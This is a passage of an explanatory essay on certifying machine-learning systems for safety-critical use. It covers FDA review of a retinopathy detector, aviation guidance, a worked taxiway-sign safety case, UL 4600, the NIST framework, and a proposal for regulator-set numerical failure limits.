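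The FDA has no general limit on errors, but it can set specific ones for a particular device. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first system to detect diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the image. The maker ran a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, where the system had to beat targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. It reached about 87% and 90%. Clinic staff took the photographs, so the trial covered the problem of unclear images, which Google's early study had left out. The FDA authorised the system for only one model of camera, which let it allow a useful product onto the market without evidence about other cameras.

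A maker who later wants to add a camera would normally need a new review. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for later changes along with the device itself. This is called a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. For a new camera, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications states that the maker will retrain the network to accept images from the new camera.
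2. The modification protocol states how the maker will collect the images, retrain and test the network, and install the update. It might require 87% sensitivity on the new camera and no loss on the old one.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks, such as the risk that retraining makes the network worse for some patients.

Under the plan, the maker can install the new version without returning to the FDA, but only if the version passes and the change stays within the device's intended use.

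Because of underspecification, a retrained network could pass the original test and still do worse elsewhere, so the protocol needs further tests. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends testing on data from several sites and reporting results separately for different groups of patients, which would make such a failure easier to spot.

After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them. This works poorly when a network becomes less accurate without obvious signs. A patient may not learn for years that the network missed their disease, and the clinic may never connect the harm to the software.

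### Aircraft

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers networks that assist people or work alongside them, but not ones that act independently. Under this guidance, the developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the data represent them, and checks that small changes to the training data or inputs do not greatly change the results. The developer also tests the network in adverse conditions and repeats the checks on the version installed in the aircraft. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications based on this work.

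Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, have been writing a more detailed joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It was still unpublished when Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, discussed it in 2025. Regulators take part in the committees writing the standard, so it is likely to influence what they accept.

Aviation sets numerical limits on how often a failure may occur, based on its severity. A failure that slightly reduces safety margins may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours, while one that could destroy the aircraft may occur at most once in a billion. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that engineers check these limits for hardware but not for software. For software, the severity of a failure determines how rigorous the development process must be. A deep network is hard to fit into this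 scheme because, although it is software and always gives the same answer to the same input, its errors are easiest to describe as a rate. Pai expects regulators to require such rates for networks.

### One claim traced down to its evidence

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. The developer starts with the system's hazards, turns them into requirements for the network, and then collects evidence about the data, the training, the tests and the installed component. Each claim in the safety case must be supported by narrower claims or by evidence.

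Pai's example shows how part of such a case could work, although Pai does not use AMLAS. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and a network checks each image. If the system finds a sign, it warns the crew. The claims run from the aircraft down to the test data:

1. The warning system malfunctions at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. The network and the software around it fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
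3. The network misses the sign in at most 10% of images that contain one.
4. A test on about 26,400 independent, representative images supports the 10% figure.

The second claim comes from dividing the permitted failures among the parts of the system. The third looks surprisingly lenient, but the network gets 12 images of each sign in the time available, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore fails only if the network misses seven or more. If each image has an independent chance p of a miss, the chance of failure is

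Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

At p = 10%, this is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit at p = 12.4%. Pai takes half the gap between 10% and 12.4% as the permitted error of the test, or 0.012, and accepts a 0.1% chance of a larger error. A standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) then gives the number of images:

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400.

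The weakest assumption is that misses are independent. Fog or glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network misses all 12 images of one sign in ten and no images of the others. It still misses 10% of images, so it passes the test, but the system fails for 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that real images are not independent, and uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements. The developer must check the finished component on real sequences. By the rule of three, confirming the second claim directly would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. At 12 images each, 26,400 images would cover only 2,200 approaches, so the image test alone would give a reviewer far too little evidence for the second claim.

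The example also doesn't cover robustness. For future work, Pai suggests dividing the permitted 12.4% between errors caused by disturbed or abnormal inputs and other errors. Robustness failures and ordinary errors would then count toward the same limit, but the developer would need to know how often abnormal inputs occur.

### Safety cases and risk registers without a pass mark

UL 4600 applies the same kind of reasoning to a whole driverless vehicle. Philip Koopman led the drafting of its first edition in 2020. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the company must explain how its safety case deals with each one or why it does not apply. It does not prescribe a design or a test. An independent assessor then reviews the case. Waymo wrote its own 12 release criteria, which partly overlap with the standard.

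UL 4600 also requires indicators that show whether the safety case remains true once the system is in use. For the aircraft system, an airline could count the signs that pilots saw and the network missed. A cluster of misses on foggy mornings would show that the independence assumption was wrong, even if no aircraft had entered a closed taxiway.

The 2023 NIST framework is much more general. It groups an organisation's work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern includes deciding who is responsible and how much risk to tolerate, a level the framework deliberately leaves the organisation to set. Map means describing the system's use and the people it could affect. Measure includes testing, and Manage includes deciding whether to proceed.

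The framework's most useful addition for robustness is the instruction to document risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. A medical developer following it would have to record, for example, that it had no images from a certain scanner. The person deciding on release could then see a gap that an average score would have hidden. But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can record a serious gap and release the system anyway.

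### The dispute over numerical limits

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose certifying systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes that the system must withstand, ε. The developer then estimates the failure probability with RoMA, the sampling method described earlier, and gRoMA, which averages RoMA's results over many inputs from a class. The system passes if a statistical upper bound on the average is no higher than δ.

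The method's main attraction is that the developer no longer chooses the pass mark. Levy and Perl compare δ, the limit on failures, to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in return for mobility. How many failures to accept is a political question that engineers have no special authority to answer. Publishing the limit also makes the developer's claim falsifiable, because another tester can repeat the sampling and show that the system exceeds it. The method needs no access to a network's settings, so a regulator could test a commercial product.

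They illustrate the proposal with a network that detects pedestrians for automatic braking. The regulator divides the total permitted risk among several conditions:

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ δ.

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the failure probabilities under glare, with a scratched lens and with ordinary sensor noise, and each w is how often that condition occurs. If lenses are scratched for 1% of driving time and sensor noise is always present, a given failure rate with scratched lenses counts a hundredth as much as the same rate with sensor noise. Levy and Perl set δ at one failure in a billion hours, the aviation limit, but report no measurements.

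That limit is far beyond what their method can show. Even if every sampled image had an estimated failure probability of zero, the Hoeffding bound would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to establish a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. At a million images per second, this would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl concede that the bound is very conservative, but even counting failures directly would require 4.6 billion independent trials with no failures. RoMA needs fewer samples around each image, but only because it assumes that its normal curve still holds six standard deviations from the average.

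The evidence for RoMA comes from much more common failures. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on ACAS Xu networks in which RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1%. In another test, on text with random character changes, RoMA estimated that a model kept its answer 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. Errors of this size are acceptable when a system fails one time in 20, but they are too large to determine whether it fails one time in a million or one in a billion.

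The units also differ, because RoMA estimates the chance that a random change to an image causes an error, while the aviation limit is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, and one wrong image may or may not make the car fail to brake. Pai's calculation supplies the missing step from image errors to an hourly rate for the runway signs. It also shows why a strict limit on a system does not always require an impossibly strict limit on its network, since the other parts can correct occasional errors.

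Aviation is a weaker precedent for numerical certificates than it first appears, because its limit of one in a billion guides the design of the whole system and engineers do not try to demonstrate it by sampling the software. Nobody could test that limit, which is also the objection to putting a maximum failure rate in AI companies' release policies.

The objections to a one-in-a-billion target don't apply to every numerical target. The targets for IDx-DR were specific to one use, and a trial of 900 patients could test them. A limit on how often a hiring program changes its answer when the layout changes would be just as practical. Regulators should probably start with limits of this kind and rely on restricted use, fallbacks and monitoring where failures are too rare to measure.

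### Inputs outside the certified range

A certificate covers only the range of inputs that the authority has chosen. The braking network might pass every test for glare, scratches and noise and still miss a pedestrian in heavy snow. Levy and Perl accept this limit and say that a monitor on the vehicle should detect conditions outside the range and bring the car to a safe stop. They also require a new certificate when the software or its surroundings change materially.

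The reply is only as good as the monitor, which needs its own evidence of robustness because a certificate for the network does not cover the monitor.

The range can also shrink because of the method's limits. If the scores do not follow a normal curve, RoMA's guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range until the scores do, and clearly marking the excluded inputs as uncertified. The remaining range would still reflect what the method can analyse, which may not be what the vehicle meets on the road. An authority could prevent this by refusing to certify any range that leaves out common conditions.

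A RoMA certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, because RoMA samples only random changes. Article 15 covers both random changes and attacks, so a developer with a RoMA certificate would still have to show separately that the system can resist adversarial examples.

### When paperwork replaces evidence

A company can also satisfy a procedure without learning whether its product is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger and left about 40% of the hazards open. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

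Supporters of safety cases reply that this was a bad safety case, and that the documents made it possible to find out afterwards who had overlooked what. The independent assessment and indicators from live use in UL 4600 are meant to prevent this from happening again. Independence helps only if the assessor has the time and authority to reject the case. Under the AI Act, most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems will not need an outside assessment before release.

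Levy and Perl think measured outcomes are the better remedy, because a record of meetings and oversight procedures contains no claim that a test could refute. A certificate can still become an empty formality if developers know the test too well. They could train a network on the certified kinds of glare and scratches until it passed, much as chatbot developers have trained models to resist known jailbreaks. A regulator that runs its own tests should therefore keep secret some of its images and some of its ways of altering them until the developer has submitted the final network.
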